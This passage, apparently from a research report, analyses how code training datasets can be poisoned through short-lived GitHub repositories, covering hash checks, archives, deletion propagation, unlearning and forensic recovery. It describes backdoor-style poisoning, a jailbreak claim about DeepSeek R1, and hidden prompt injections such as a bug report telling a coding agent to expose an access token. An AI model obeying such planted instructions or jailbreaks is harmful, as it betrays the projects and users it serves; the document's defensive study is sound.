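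NVIDIA could remove the ambiguity by including a full SHA-256 hash for each of the 146 million files in its latest list. This would add only about 4.7 GB to the list's current 8.2 GB, and users could then check every file, wherever they got it.

RefineCode, another training dataset, is also only partly available. In *Refine code clarification*, gmfirefox quotes RefineCode's builders as saying that legal considerations prevent them from releasing the complete source code. They had released metadata for about half of the files, those that also appear in The Stack v2. For those files, users can presumably use the archive as well.

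### How The Stack avoids most of the problem

The Stack v2 also distributes only an index, but its SWHIDs point to Software Heritage's copies, so nothing that later happens to a repository on GitHub changes what users download.

Users can also check the files they receive against the identifiers, but BigCode's example code fetches a file, converts its text to a standard encoding and prints it without recomputing the hash. Anyone who copies this code is trusting Software Heritage's storage to return the right file. Users who want to check need to compute the hash before the conversion, because the conversion can change the bytes.

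The Stack v3 includes the content itself. In the full version, each file's content ID is the SHA-1 hash of its text.

It still leaves some files for users to fetch. Hugging Face lists 43.9 billion files in the repositories it crawled, but 28.3 billion of these entries, or 64%, come without content. They fall into two groups:

- For 13.5 billion entries, the crawler never captured the content. These include binary files and files larger than 5 MB, and the dataset has no hash for them.
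- For 14.8 billion entries, the crawler captured some text but couldn't identify its language. The dataset gives a hash of the text but leaves the text out.

Hugging Face suggests that users who need these files can download them from GitHub with the repository's name and commit ID. Someone training a model on a rare programming language might well do so. If they request the listed commit, they will get the original file or nothing. But if they download the newest version of the repository, the owner can give them a different file. Users could detect this with the hash for the 14.8 billion text files, but they have only the commit ID to rely on for the other 13.5 billion files.

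### Checking downloads against a hash

Carlini and colleagues proposed hash checks for image datasets, which can't easily switch to an archive. The builder computes a hash *h* of each file when first collecting it and publishes the hash with the list. A user who later downloads a file *x* from the same address computes its hash *H*(*x*) and keeps the file only if

*H*(*x*) = *h*

They recommend SHA-256 for this, since nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

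Publishing hashes protects users only if their download script checks them. Two of the ten datasets in the study, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each and found that only one per dataset could check the hashes. The PubFig script did so only if users ran a second program.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six more datasets added SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual 12M, CC-3M and all four LAION datasets in the study. That left COYO-700M and VGG Face without them.

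The check is expensive for images. The researchers had the original files of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023:

| CC-3M images | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Originally downloaded in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online and identical | 1.1 million | 33% |

A user who accepted only exact matches would therefore lose 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online. Most of these changes are probably harmless. Resizing a picture or saving it in a different format changes its bytes, and therefore its hash, even if the picture looks the same.

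Checking images with a perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them. Carlini and colleagues reject this because an attacker can make a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

### Why exact matching suits code

Code has no equivalent of the automatic resizing of images, and editing a file leaves earlier commits unchanged. If a user downloads the listed commit, every file should match its hash. No one seems to have published a measurement of this, but a mismatch would be unusual enough to investigate, whereas mismatches were normal in CC-3M.

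A user who downloads the newest version of each repository and then checks the hashes would lose every file that has changed since the builder made the list. Exact matching therefore works best together with commit IDs or an archive.

Some harmless mismatches would remain. Git can change line endings when it copies files to a Windows computer, and a dataset builder may convert text from one encoding to another. Hugging Face also removes personal data from the training version of The Stack v3, so a file that contained an email address will differ from the original on GitHub. Builders can avoid confusion by saying exactly which bytes they hashed.

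Storing hashes takes little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for the 3.28 billion files in The Stack v2 would need about 105 GB, compared with 67.5 TB for the files themselves.

### What a hash can't do

A matching hash shows only that a file is the one the builder captured, and that file may already have been poisoned. In the earlier example of the ten-day repository, a hash made on the day of capture would match the planted code and help to preserve it. Hash checks stop attackers from changing code after it enters the list, so an attacker who owns a repository would plant the poisoned code before capture.

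Git, Software Heritage's file identifiers and The Stack v3 all use SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker could in theory prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, let a builder list the harmless file, and later replace it with the harmful one. This requires making both files in advance. An attacker who takes over an abandoned name would instead need to match the hash of a file that somebody else wrote, and nobody is known to be able to do that.

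A SHA-1 collision attack looks impractical for source code, even for the owner of a repository. The known collisions depend on blocks of random-looking bytes, which would be conspicuous in a program and might not be valid text. Git has also checked for signs of the known attacks since 2017. A new dataset might as well use SHA-256, but for existing datasets the more urgent problem is that users don't check the hashes they have.

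Missing files are a more ordinary problem. A download program normally skips a file it can't find or that fails the check, and the user may never notice. Two people who download the same list a year apart can end up with different training sets, even without an attack. An owner could also withdraw harmless code on purpose, to make a planted version elsewhere a larger share of what remains. Users can at least count missing files and failed checks separately. For code, a missing file usually means somebody deleted a repository, but a failed check should be rare.

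### Trusting the host

Users of an archive or a self-contained dataset depend on whoever stores the copies instead of on millions of repository owners. This is better because one organisation is much easier to watch than millions of owners, but that organisation also becomes a more attractive target.

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began when a malicious dataset ran code on the company machine that was processing it. The intruder then obtained credentials and spread to other systems over a weekend. The company reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models or datasets, but was still assessing whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data.

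Other people can't easily confirm the statement for The Stack v3, because Hugging Face stores the files and their hashes in the same place. An intruder with enough access could change both, and a user would need an older copy, or a list of hashes from somewhere else, to notice.

The Stack v2 is somewhat better protected because Hugging Face hosts the list and Software Heritage supplies the files. If an intruder replaced a file in Software Heritage's storage, its hash would no longer match the one in the list. An intruder at Hugging Face could still change the list to point to another file in the archive, and the hash check would succeed.

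Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their defence assumes an honest maintainer who gives everyone the same list. They suggest publishing the lists in a public log, like those that record the security certificates issued to websites. Anyone could then check whether a maintainer, or an intruder, had given different lists to different people.

Legitimate changes make tampering harder to detect. For example, BigCode regularly removes code from The Stack v2 when developers ask it to, and requires users to update their copies. A log of numbered versions would let users distinguish these removals from tampering.

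### Code that arrives during training

Some training no longer uses a fixed set of files. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. A coding task might be a repository with a bug and tests that the model's fix must pass. To run the tests, the training system also needs the libraries the repository depends on.

If the system downloads any of this by name when training begins, it can again change between being listed and being downloaded. No one seems to have measured how often this happens in training, but Schmidt and colleagues' study shows how it happens when programmers build apps. They found 5,137 CocoaPods libraries that depended on abandoned GitHub addresses, and only 33 of these libraries gave a commit ID for every version.

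Build tools often keep a record of the versions they used, but it may protect less than it appears to:

- CocoaPods stores a hash of the library's description, which doesn't cover the code.
- Carthage, another tool for iPhone apps, records version numbers without any hash unless the programmer specifies a commit ID.
- Apple's Swift Package Manager records commit IDs, but if somebody moves a version label to a different commit, the next build updates the record to match.

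Pinning the main repository to one commit doesn't pin its dependencies. A training environment that installed the newest litellm during the two and a half hours when the hijacked release was available would have received the malicious version, even if its own code hadn't changed in a year. The immediate danger would be stolen passwords rather than poisoned data, because the malicious code would run on the training system.

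Software companies already have this problem when they test their programs automatically. GitHub (2025) recommends that they pin each dependency in GitHub Actions to a full commit ID, and administrators have been able to enforce this since August 2025. Schmidt and colleagues note that npm no longer downloads dependencies from GitHub addresses by default as of version 12, released in July 2026.

A training team can avoid most of the risk by installing everything once, checking it, and storing the result as a container image for every later run. As with a self-contained dataset, anything harmful that the team misses will be in every run.

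## What remains after the repository is deleted?

When somebody deletes a repository from GitHub, its old address stops working, but much of the code usually survives elsewhere.

| Where | What survives | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub itself | The repository, which its owner can restore | Usually 90 days |
| Public forks | The code as it was when somebody forked it, and often later commits | Until the forks disappear too |
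| Hidden commits on GitHub | Versions that a force-push dropped from a branch | Often years |
| GH Archive | Names, dates and commit IDs, but no files | Indefinitely so far |
| Software Heritage | The history up to the archive's last successful visit | Indefinitely, apart from takedowns |
| Private copies and package mirrors | Whatever their owners downloaded | Until those owners delete it |
| Search caches | Some individual pages | Unknown |
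| Training datasets | Usually the newest files at capture | Until the builder removes them, and longer in copies that users already have |

According to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*, a deleted repository can be restored within 90 days unless its forks still exist. A repository that is missing today may therefore be back next month.

### Forks and hidden commits

GitHub treats a repository and its forks as one network. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, when the owner deletes a public repository or makes it private, its public forks stay online and the oldest active one becomes the head of the network.

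A fork that takes the deleted original's place could bring planted code into a later crawl. The crawler for The Stack v3 skipped forks with fewer than five stars. GitHub presumably no longer labels the replacement as a fork, so a crawler that relied on the label would stop skipping it.

Forks also preserve code that their owners never copied. *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, Leon's report for the security firm Truffle Security, describes an owner who published a commit to a repository after somebody had forked it, then deleted the repository. Anyone who knew the commit ID could still read the commit through the fork. Leon also found 40 working API keys (passwords for programs) in deleted forks of three popular repositories from a large AI company. In IT Brew's *Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024), Truffle's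 chief executive explains that users tend to think of a fork as a separate copy.

A force-push leaves similar traces. GitHub often keeps the commits it removes from a branch, and GH Archive records the ID of the commit the branch previously pointed to. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov used these records to check every push since 2020 that had moved a branch without adding anything new, which developers often do to undo a mistake. Brizinov reports finding thousands of working passwords and keys, although Truffle's own summary of the research puts the number in the hundreds. One key gave full control over the repositories of Istio, a widely used networking project.

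In *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*, Leon counted 15 million force-pushes, excluding those that also added new commits. In a survey of 1,500 repositories, each push led to an average of 3.68 hidden commits, which would mean about 55 million in total. The true number may be higher because of the excluded pushes. Some of the commits Leon looked for were gone, probably because of routine cleanup or a request to GitHub's support staff, so the claim in his earlier report that deleted data remains available "forever" is too strong.

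Hidden commits are unlikely to poison many models, because most crawlers copy only the default branch. The main exception among documented datasets is the pull requests in StarCoder2's training data. Hidden commits can be very useful to an investigator, though. If an owner plants a file, waits for a crawler to copy it and then removes it with a force-push, GitHub may still have the original version.

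### Records of events

GH Archive is often the best evidence that a deleted repository existed. GitHub also provides recent events, but it announced in *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024) that from 30 January 2025 it would keep them for 30 days instead of 90. Someone investigating a repository that disappeared two months ago now has to rely on outside records.

These records have probably become less detailed. GitHub (2025) announced that it would remove commit summaries from push events on 7 October 2025. It described this as "no loss of data", because users can request the details separately, but they can't do that once the owner has deleted the repository. GH Archive collects the same events, so its records of later pushes presumably lack the summaries too.

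In *The Forensic Trail On GitHub*, a conference talk about investigating attacks, McCarthy and Cohen (2025) also note that GitHub doesn't publish every event, and that outside collections miss some of those it does publish.

### Search caches and chatbots

Search engines also keep copies of pages. In 2024, the security firm Lasso found that Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot separate from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, could show code from one of Lasso's private repositories. The repository had briefly been public by mistake, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved a copy.

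To see how common this was, Lasso used GH Archive data to list repositories that organisations had made public at any point in 2024, checked which ones no longer opened, and searched Bing for saved pages from them. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports that the researchers recovered material, including more than 300 passwords and keys, from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations. It doesn't give the number of missing repositories they searched for, so the share that survived in Bing's cache is unknown.

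Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. According to TechSpot, Microsoft rated it low severity and removed the cached results from Bing in December, but a press release from Lasso (2025) dates the removal to January. Either way, the fix was incomplete, because on 14 January 2025 Lasso's researchers could still use Copilot to retrieve code from a repository that had disappeared from GitHub during a lawsuit by Microsoft over misuse of its AI services.

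Lasso's experiment doesn't support its advice that companies should assume a language model or search engine will probably collect anything they make public, even for a moment, for future training. Copilot appears to have looked up a saved page when somebody asked a question, which doesn't require the underlying model to have trained on that page. A search engine may also visit a page much sooner than a dataset builder does. In the earlier model of a 90-day crawl, code that is public for one day has about a 1% chance of being captured.

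### How removals reach The Stack

Deletion propagation, the removal from a dataset of what has disappeared from its source, has been slow and partial in The Stack.

| Version | Leaves out requests made before | Also leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | February 2023 | Some files flagged as malicious |
| 1.3 | 29 July 2026 | Repositories of users and organisations no longer on GitHub |
| 2.0.1 | 20 October 2023 | Nothing further listed |
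| 2.1.0 | 9 April 2024 | Repositories that Software Heritage found unreachable or private |

For version 3, Hugging Face promises to remove repositories in patch releases when their owners opt out.

Version 1.3 appears in a recent copy of BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*. Its rule concerns accounts, so it would catch a planted repository if the owner had closed their account, but apparently not if they had deleted only the repository. The rule could also miss a repository if BigCode looked up accounts by name and somebody else had registered the abandoned name, because the repository would seem to belong to an existing user. GitHub's repository numbers could have revealed the change of account, but Version 1 doesn't include them.

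Version 2.1.0 checked individual repositories instead, though only as of Software Heritage's last attempted visit.

These removals also came late. In *Datasets*, BigCode planned to update the first version every three months, though it said the schedule could change. The last opt-outs in version 1.3 came nearly three and a half years after those in version 1.2. The original schedule would have produced about 13 updates in that time.

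The opt-out process is of limited use against poisoning because BigCode checks that the person making the request owns the repository. An attacker who wants the code to stay in the dataset won't ask for its removal, and anyone else who finds the code can't opt it out and would have to report it to BigCode as malicious. But if an intruder has altered someone's project, the owner can ask BigCode to remove particular commits and leave the rest.

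Anyone who downloads The Stack must agree to keep their copy up to date. For the first version, BigCode says it will email users when the latest usable version changes, and anyone who shares the dataset must impose the same terms on the recipients. Many careful users probably update because of these terms, but a user who ignores the email still has the old files. The terms concern copies of the dataset and don't require anyone to retrain a model.

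In *Legal issue(s)*, a post on the dataset's discussion page, the developer arborelia complained that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 even though version 2.1 had dropped the developer's code. arborelia also objected that BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on the older version despite telling users to update. Version 2.1.0 didn't exist when BigCode trained the model, but StarCoder2 still learned from repositories that BigCode later removed.

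Old versions are useful in investigations. An auditor can compare 2.0.1 with 2.1.0 to find out which repositories BigCode removed. If Hugging Face withdrew the older list to respect developers' wishes, the public could no longer make that comparison, so it would make sense to keep a restricted copy for auditors.

### What removal does to a trained model

During training, a program repeatedly shows the model some of the data and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model doesn't store each file separately, and the effects of one file are mixed with those of millions of others. Deleting the file from the dataset after training doesn't change the weights.

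The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the planted files, but this costs as much as the first training run. Developers can save some of the cost by restarting from a copy saved before the model was trained on any of those files. The saving would be small for a model like StarCoder2, which went through its data about five times. In a random order, a given file would first appear about 10% of the way through training on average, so the developers would have to repeat the other 90%. If the attacker had scattered the files across many repositories, the first would probably appear almost immediately.

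Retraining might work even if the developers couldn't find every planted file. Souly and colleagues found a threshold for text somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. If it also applied to code, reducing 250 planted files to 100 would be enough, but this would need to be tested before anyone relied on it.

A cheaper option is to continue training the existing model on clean data, but the planted behaviour may fade slowly, so developers would need to check whether it had gone.

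Unlearning methods are meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on particular files, without retraining it. One approach is to train the model to predict those files badly. But a model could stop reproducing a planted encryption library and still suggest ECB in new programs, as the attacker intended. Developers would therefore need to test it on programs unlike the planted ones. If the bad behaviour appears only after a particular phrase, they could still miss it unless they knew the phrase.

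Both unlearning and retraining require the developers to know which files to remove, so they benefit from the copies that survive a deletion.

### Is a missing repository a warning sign?

Most repositories that disappear soon after a crawl are probably harmless, though the timing may look suspicious. People delete old homework, abandon experiments and make projects private.

About 38% of the repositories listed for version 1 of The Stack were already missing at the time of the download. BigCode says their owners had deleted them, but that probably doesn't explain every case. As Lasso notes, GitHub returns the same error for a deleted repository as for a private one, and GitHub also removes some accounts itself. Some of the names came from 2015, so the 38% reflects up to seven years of disappearances, and the figure for a single year would probably be lower.

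An invented example shows how little a disappearance means by itself. Suppose a dataset has 224 million repositories, of which 100 are poisoned, and 20% of all repositories disappear within some period. That makes 44.8 million missing repositories. Even if all 100 poisoned ones are among them, the chance that a missing repository is poisoned is

100 / 44,800,000 ≈ 2.2 in a million

The chance that a given repository was poisoned is about 0.45 in a million before checking whether it is missing, and five times as high if it is. But at one minute each, reviewing all the missing repositories would take more than 370 years of full-time work.

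The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(poisoned | missing) = P(poisoned) × P(missing | poisoned) / P(missing)

How strongly a disappearance suggests poisoning depends on how often poisoned repositories disappear compared with all repositories. If 20% of all repositories disappear, a disappearance can raise the probability of poisoning by at most a factor of five. If poisoned repositories also disappear 20% of the time, it doesn't change the probability at all. That could easily happen with code that is merely insecure, because an owner whose code nobody notices has little reason to delete it.

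A repository's disappearance is stronger evidence of poisoning where ordinary repositories rarely disappear. He, Yang and colleagues found that only about 5% of the ordinary repositories they checked with at least 50 stars had disappeared, so for popular repositories a disappearance could raise the probability of poisoning by a factor of up to about 20. Repositories with bought stars disappeared far more often, but nobody knows whether repositories planted to poison training data do too.

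Disappearances are also more useful once an investigator has a short list. McCarthy and Cohen treat missing users and forks as possible evidence of an attack, alongside signs such as backdated commits, copied commit messages and throwaway email addresses. They warn that defenders often delete evidence while cleaning up.

Suppose an investigator finds 40 repositories with the same unusual encryption code, and 35 of them have disappeared. If 20% of repositories normally disappear, we would expect to lose about eight. The difference would be a good reason to look more closely, but if all 35 belonged to one account, closing that one account could explain all the disappearances.

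### What an investigator can recover

How far an investigation gets depends mostly on whether the developer published the training data. Suppose a company notices that its code model keeps suggesting ECB and suspects a library that has disappeared from GitHub. The next table compares a model trained on The Stack v2 with one whose developer hasn't disclosed its data.

| Question | The Stack v2 | Undisclosed dataset |
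|---|---|---|
| Did the dataset include the file? | Anyone can look up its identifier in the version the developer used | Only the developer can check |
| When did the crawler or archive copy it? | The dataset gives the date of the archive's visit | Perhaps a collection period lasting months or years |
| What did the file contain? | Software Heritage can supply it, unless staff have removed it | A fork or archive may have a copy, but perhaps not the version the model saw |
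| Where did it come from? | The dataset gives the repository's name, GitHub number and commit ID | GH Archive may have records if the investigator already suspects a particular repository |
| Did later versions drop it? | Anyone can compare the lists | Only the developer knows |

With The Stack v2, an investigator can start from the suspicious code and trace it back to its source. BigCode also includes the repository's creation date according to GitHub and the date of its latest event in GH Archive. These dates help because an attacker can put a false date on a commit. A commit dated 2017 in a repository created in 2023 might come from an honest developer moving an old project to GitHub, or from an attacker trying to make new code look established.

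If the developer hasn't disclosed its dataset, the investigator may be able to prove that the library was public in March and gone by April, and even recover every file, but that wouldn't show that the developer's crawler visited in between. The investigator could prompt the model to complete passages from the library. An exact reproduction of a long, unusual passage would be good evidence that the model was trained on some copy of it. But a failure to reproduce the passage would prove little, since models learn from many files that they can't repeat word for word.

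Even finding a suspected file in an open dataset doesn't prove that it caused the bad suggestions. Plenty of programmers have used ECB by mistake, and their code may be in the same dataset. To tell whether the suspected files were responsible, the developer would have to train comparable models with and without them. A smaller model might be enough for a first test, but only people with the original training data could run it properly.

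## Has anyone done this?

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which someone published a repository to poison a model, a crawler copied it, and the owner then deleted the original, though this is based on a limited search of research papers and news reports. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they published their study.

Parts of the sequence have happened. People have put faulty code online for AI crawlers to find, and a public archive has copied some of it. Dataset builders have also found malware in their collections. But nobody has shown that a model learned anything harmful from the faulty code or the malware.

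### The search for split-view attacks

Anyone could have bought the expired domains in the image datasets, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether somebody already had. They looked for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset's release. They used public registration records to find when each domain was last purchased. To find changed images, they compared either exact hashes or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a CLIP model computes from pictures and that are similar for pictures that look similar.

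For CC-3M they had the original files to compare against. Among domains with more than ten images, a similarity comparison flagged only one, which belonged to a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. Exact hashes flagged two more domains, but both still had their original owners, who had let the registration records lapse. The images on those two domains differed from the originals only in their encoding.

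The researchers had only the embeddings of the LAION-400M images, not the original files. They compared these embeddings with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, about 183 million images had changed by their measure, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious.

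The CC-3M result is fairly good evidence that nobody had bought that dataset's larger domains to poison it. The LAION-400M result is weaker evidence, because the researchers examined only about one in a thousand of the domains with changed images. An attacker could also have chosen a replacement image with nearly the same embedding as the original.

Someone could do a similar search for code by using GitHub's repository numbers to find names in The Stack v2 or v3 that now belong to a different repository, then checking what the new owners have published. No one seems to have done this. The search would miss an owner who planted code before the crawl and deleted it afterwards, since the repository would have had only one owner and its contents need not have changed.

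### Did a GitHub repository jailbreak DeepSeek?

The best-known claim of successful poisoning through GitHub concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Pliny the Liberator, who writes jailbreaks under that pseudonym, had published them for more than 25 models in a GitHub repository. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this repository and that R1 learned to drop its restrictions as a result.

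Their evidence is a single prompt, which told R1 to research what Pliny says about "liberating" models and then liberate itself. The prompt worked without an internet connection, so they concluded that R1 must have learned the behaviour in training.

Being offline rules out a live search. But R1 could have known about Pliny from news articles or social media, and it might have obeyed a similar prompt that named nobody. Figueroa and Pliny don't report trying the prompt with an invented name, or asking R1 to recite unusual passages from the repository. Outsiders can't check the training data, because DeepSeek hasn't released it.

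A similar jailbreak from around the same time shows how easily people can mistake another kind of attack for poisoning. Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene song lyrics. According to *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* in The Stack (the technology news site, not the dataset), some observers described this as poisoned training data. Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched text that Pliny had placed online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security firm Cato Networks, classed it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in something it reads while doing a task. He added that the same text could poison a model that trained on it.

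DeepSeek may well have collected Pliny's repository, which was public and widely discussed. The claim that it changed R1 is unproven and comes from the repository's owner and an employee of 0DIN, which sells AI security products. In any case, the repository contained prompts rather than faulty code, and neither person mentions deleting anything.

### Faulty code for AI crawlers

Poison Fountain, a web service that produces faulty code and text for AI crawlers, is a much better documented attempt. Its developer describes the output as poisoned training data. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project was asking website owners to hide links to this material in their pages. Owners can also set up their sites to send suspected AI crawlers to it.

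Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from the service and had three people check some of them for errors. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code samples, usually broken logic or misuse of a real library function. One Swift sample, for example, had two branches swapped, so it discarded a value when there was one to save.

The researchers then searched Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026 and found 14 pages from Poison Fountain, ten of which contained code. These pages are the closest known example of code that was planted for training and then disappeared. Poison Fountain generates a new page for every request, so a reviewer who visits the same address will see different code from what the crawler copied. The archive may have the only remaining copy, even though nobody deleted anything.

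Fourteen pages are very few, though, and all of them came from the developer's own server. Zhang and colleagues also checked one independent site that used the service, and Common Crawl had no record of it. They didn't train a model on the output, so its effect is unknown. Even larger amounts of it may have little effect. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used all taught the same response to the same phrase, whereas Poison Fountain's mistakes vary from page to page. A model trained on these mistakes might write slightly worse code, but it probably wouldn't learn one particular flaw.

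Most code datasets take files from repositories, so a page in Common Crawl wouldn't normally enter them. But a tool called Slopinator packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub, which is very close to what an owner-attacker would do. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, because they would have had to publish such repositories themselves, but they ran Poison Fountain's code through StarCoder2's filters. 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, so these filters would be unlikely to stop Slopinator's repositories if they were on a crawler's list. No one seems to have counted the repositories or looked for them in a dataset. The tool is probably not very popular, since only two of the 931,640 Reddit posts in the study discussed using it.

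Zhang and colleagues traced one page into a released training set. It came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless text to waste their time. Common Crawl copied 53 pages of the maze in its 2025 crawls. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb, a large text dataset, that came from two of those crawls, and found one maze page among more than 443 million documents. Its timestamp matched the Common Crawl copy's to the second. The page had passed FineWeb's filters, though one page of nonsense is very unlikely to affect a model.

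### Malware in code datasets

Code datasets have contained malware. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on BigCode's first large code model, reports that a scanner flagged 654 files in The Stack as unsafe. BigCode removed them before releasing version 1.2, the source of the model's training data, so StarCoder didn't learn from those files. BigCode hadn't fully scanned the first release and asked users to report anything they found.

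Nobody has shown that whoever wrote these files meant to poison a model. Malware authors usually want people to run their programs, and a crawler can copy the files even if they never intended that. The published accounts also don't give the lifetimes of the repositories, so it is unclear whether any had disappeared by the time the scanner flagged the files. Apparently nobody has published a search of The Stack for known short-lived malware repositories.

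### Instructions hidden for coding agents

People already write text on GitHub for machines to read. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an AI agent receives. After filtering and manual review, they found 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to AI systems.

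About two-thirds of these were notes that projects left for their own agents. Most of the rest restricted what agents could do or told them how to write. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one in every 3.3 million items. A separate search of READMEs, the introductory files of repositories, found four more attacks. In one attack from July 2026, an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini CLI contained a hidden instruction to expose the project's access token.

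The study covers agents that read GitHub while they work, and it doesn't measure training. Its method also wouldn't find planted code, because that code is fully visible. About one in five attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which shows that some attackers study how a project uses AI before they write to it. Some of the attack text could also enter a training set by accident if a builder collected GitHub issues, as BigCode did for StarCoder2, and didn't remove hidden comments.

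### How much does the lack of cases tell us?

It depends on how likely people would be to notice an attack. Suppose there have been *n* attacks, and that someone would discover and publish each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that no reports exist is then

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Chance of noticing each attack | 1 attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
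| 5% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |

If people noticed one attack in five, the lack of reports would be good evidence that there haven't been ten attacks. If they noticed only one in a hundred, it would be very weak evidence against ten and wouldn't rule out a hundred.

The chance is probably low for subtle attacks on code. One reason is that the source may be gone, and the records that could reveal it have become much thinner. Nakibly and Babo compared GH Archive with their own complete collection of new issues and found that the archive held only about 2% as many in August 2026. Its descriptions of pull requests stop in October 2025, so it is much less reliable for investigating recent events than older ones. The hourly capture of issues described earlier has become just as unreliable, and a dataset built from GH Archive today would therefore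 miss most planted messages.

Developers also rarely publish their training data, so an outsider who finds a suspicious repository usually can't tell whether a model trained on it.

Finally, a successful attack may look like ordinary bad code. Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data* began with the question of why language models tell programmers to write passwords and keys directly into their code, a well-known security mistake. The company searched Common Crawl's December 2024 archive and found thousands of working passwords and keys that people had published this way. (Despite the title, it had access only to Common Crawl, which it says DeepSeek trains on, not to DeepSeek's own dataset.) Careless programmers are enough to explain the bad advice, and the models' answers would look the same if someone had also planted examples on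 purpose.

The files might not look suspicious either. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025), which proposes ways to find vulnerable code in The Stack v2, notes that many vulnerabilities don't fit the simple patterns that automated tools look for. It also suggests that code nobody has ever modified may be little used and poorly tested. A planted repository that was online for ten days would probably fall into this group, along with many abandoned projects.

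### Why attackers may not have bothered

Another, simpler explanation for the lack of cases may be that attackers have faster and more reliable methods. The hijacked litellm release reached people's machines within hours. Someone who poisons a code model may wait a year or more for a crawl, a dataset and a finished model. A programmer must then accept the bad suggestion, the attacker must find and exploit the resulting program, and any of these steps can fail.

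Influencing what a model reads while it answers is usually easier than influencing its training. Kevin Breen of the security firm Immersive Labs told The Stack that attackers would find it much easier to poison the outside sources an AI system consults. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The groups could check the result by typing a question, and could have tried something else the next day if the attempt had failed.

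Poisoners get some feedback, though not much. Anyone can look up a file in The Stack or prompt a public model. An attacker would immediately recognise an odd response they had planted for a rare phrase, but would find it much harder to tell whether they had increased ECB suggestions, because the model might have made them anyway. If the dataset is undisclosed, they also can't tell whether the crawler, the filters or the training caused a failure.

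This is a convincing reason to expect few attacks from criminals who want quick money. It applies less to someone who wants the same weakness in many programs, can wait several years and doesn't want to be traced. Publishing a repository takes almost no effort, so even a small chance of success might make it worthwhile for that person.

Some people also try poisoning without proof that it works. Poison Fountain's developer released 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, though there was no published evidence that it had changed a model. Zhang and colleagues could study the service because its developer advertised it on Reddit, and the DeepSeek claim is public because Figueroa and Pliny publicised it. Someone who quietly planted insecure code and then deleted it would have good reason not to publicise it.

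## Which defences work against short-lived poison, and what do they cost?

Dataset builders can defend against short-lived poison by changing when they copy code, waiting before they release it, checking how long it has been public, or examining the code itself. Hash checks don't help, because a file that was already harmful when the crawler copied it will still match its hash. Researchers have estimated the effect of the timing defences only for Wikipedia. For code, the only measurements come from malware and poison detectors, and how well the other defences work has to be inferred.

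### Copying in a random order

An attacker could predict when Wikipedia would copy an article because the dump went through the articles in numerical order. Carlini and colleagues suggested shuffling the order and spreading the dump over a longer period. The attacker would still know when the dump began, but only an edit that lasted for the whole dump would be sure to be included.

If editors take a time Δ to undo a bad edit and the dump lasts *W*, the share of articles protected is

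1 − Δ/*W*

With an average delay of 2.5 hours and a dump spread over 24 hours, this comes to about 89.5%.

A fair comparison for the remaining 10.5% is the 32% of bad edits that last for more than an hour, since an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. On that comparison, shuffling cuts the attacker's chances from roughly one in three to one in ten. The researchers gave a lower figure, 6.5%, for their attack on the real dump, but this is a strict lower bound that counts every doubtful case as a failure, so it doesn't show that shuffling makes things worse.

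The true protection is probably a little weaker. About 10% of reversions took more than a day, and an edit that lasts all day gets into the dump regardless of the order. These slow reversions alone account for nearly all of the 10.5%. An attacker with several accounts could also keep restoring an edit after each reversion.

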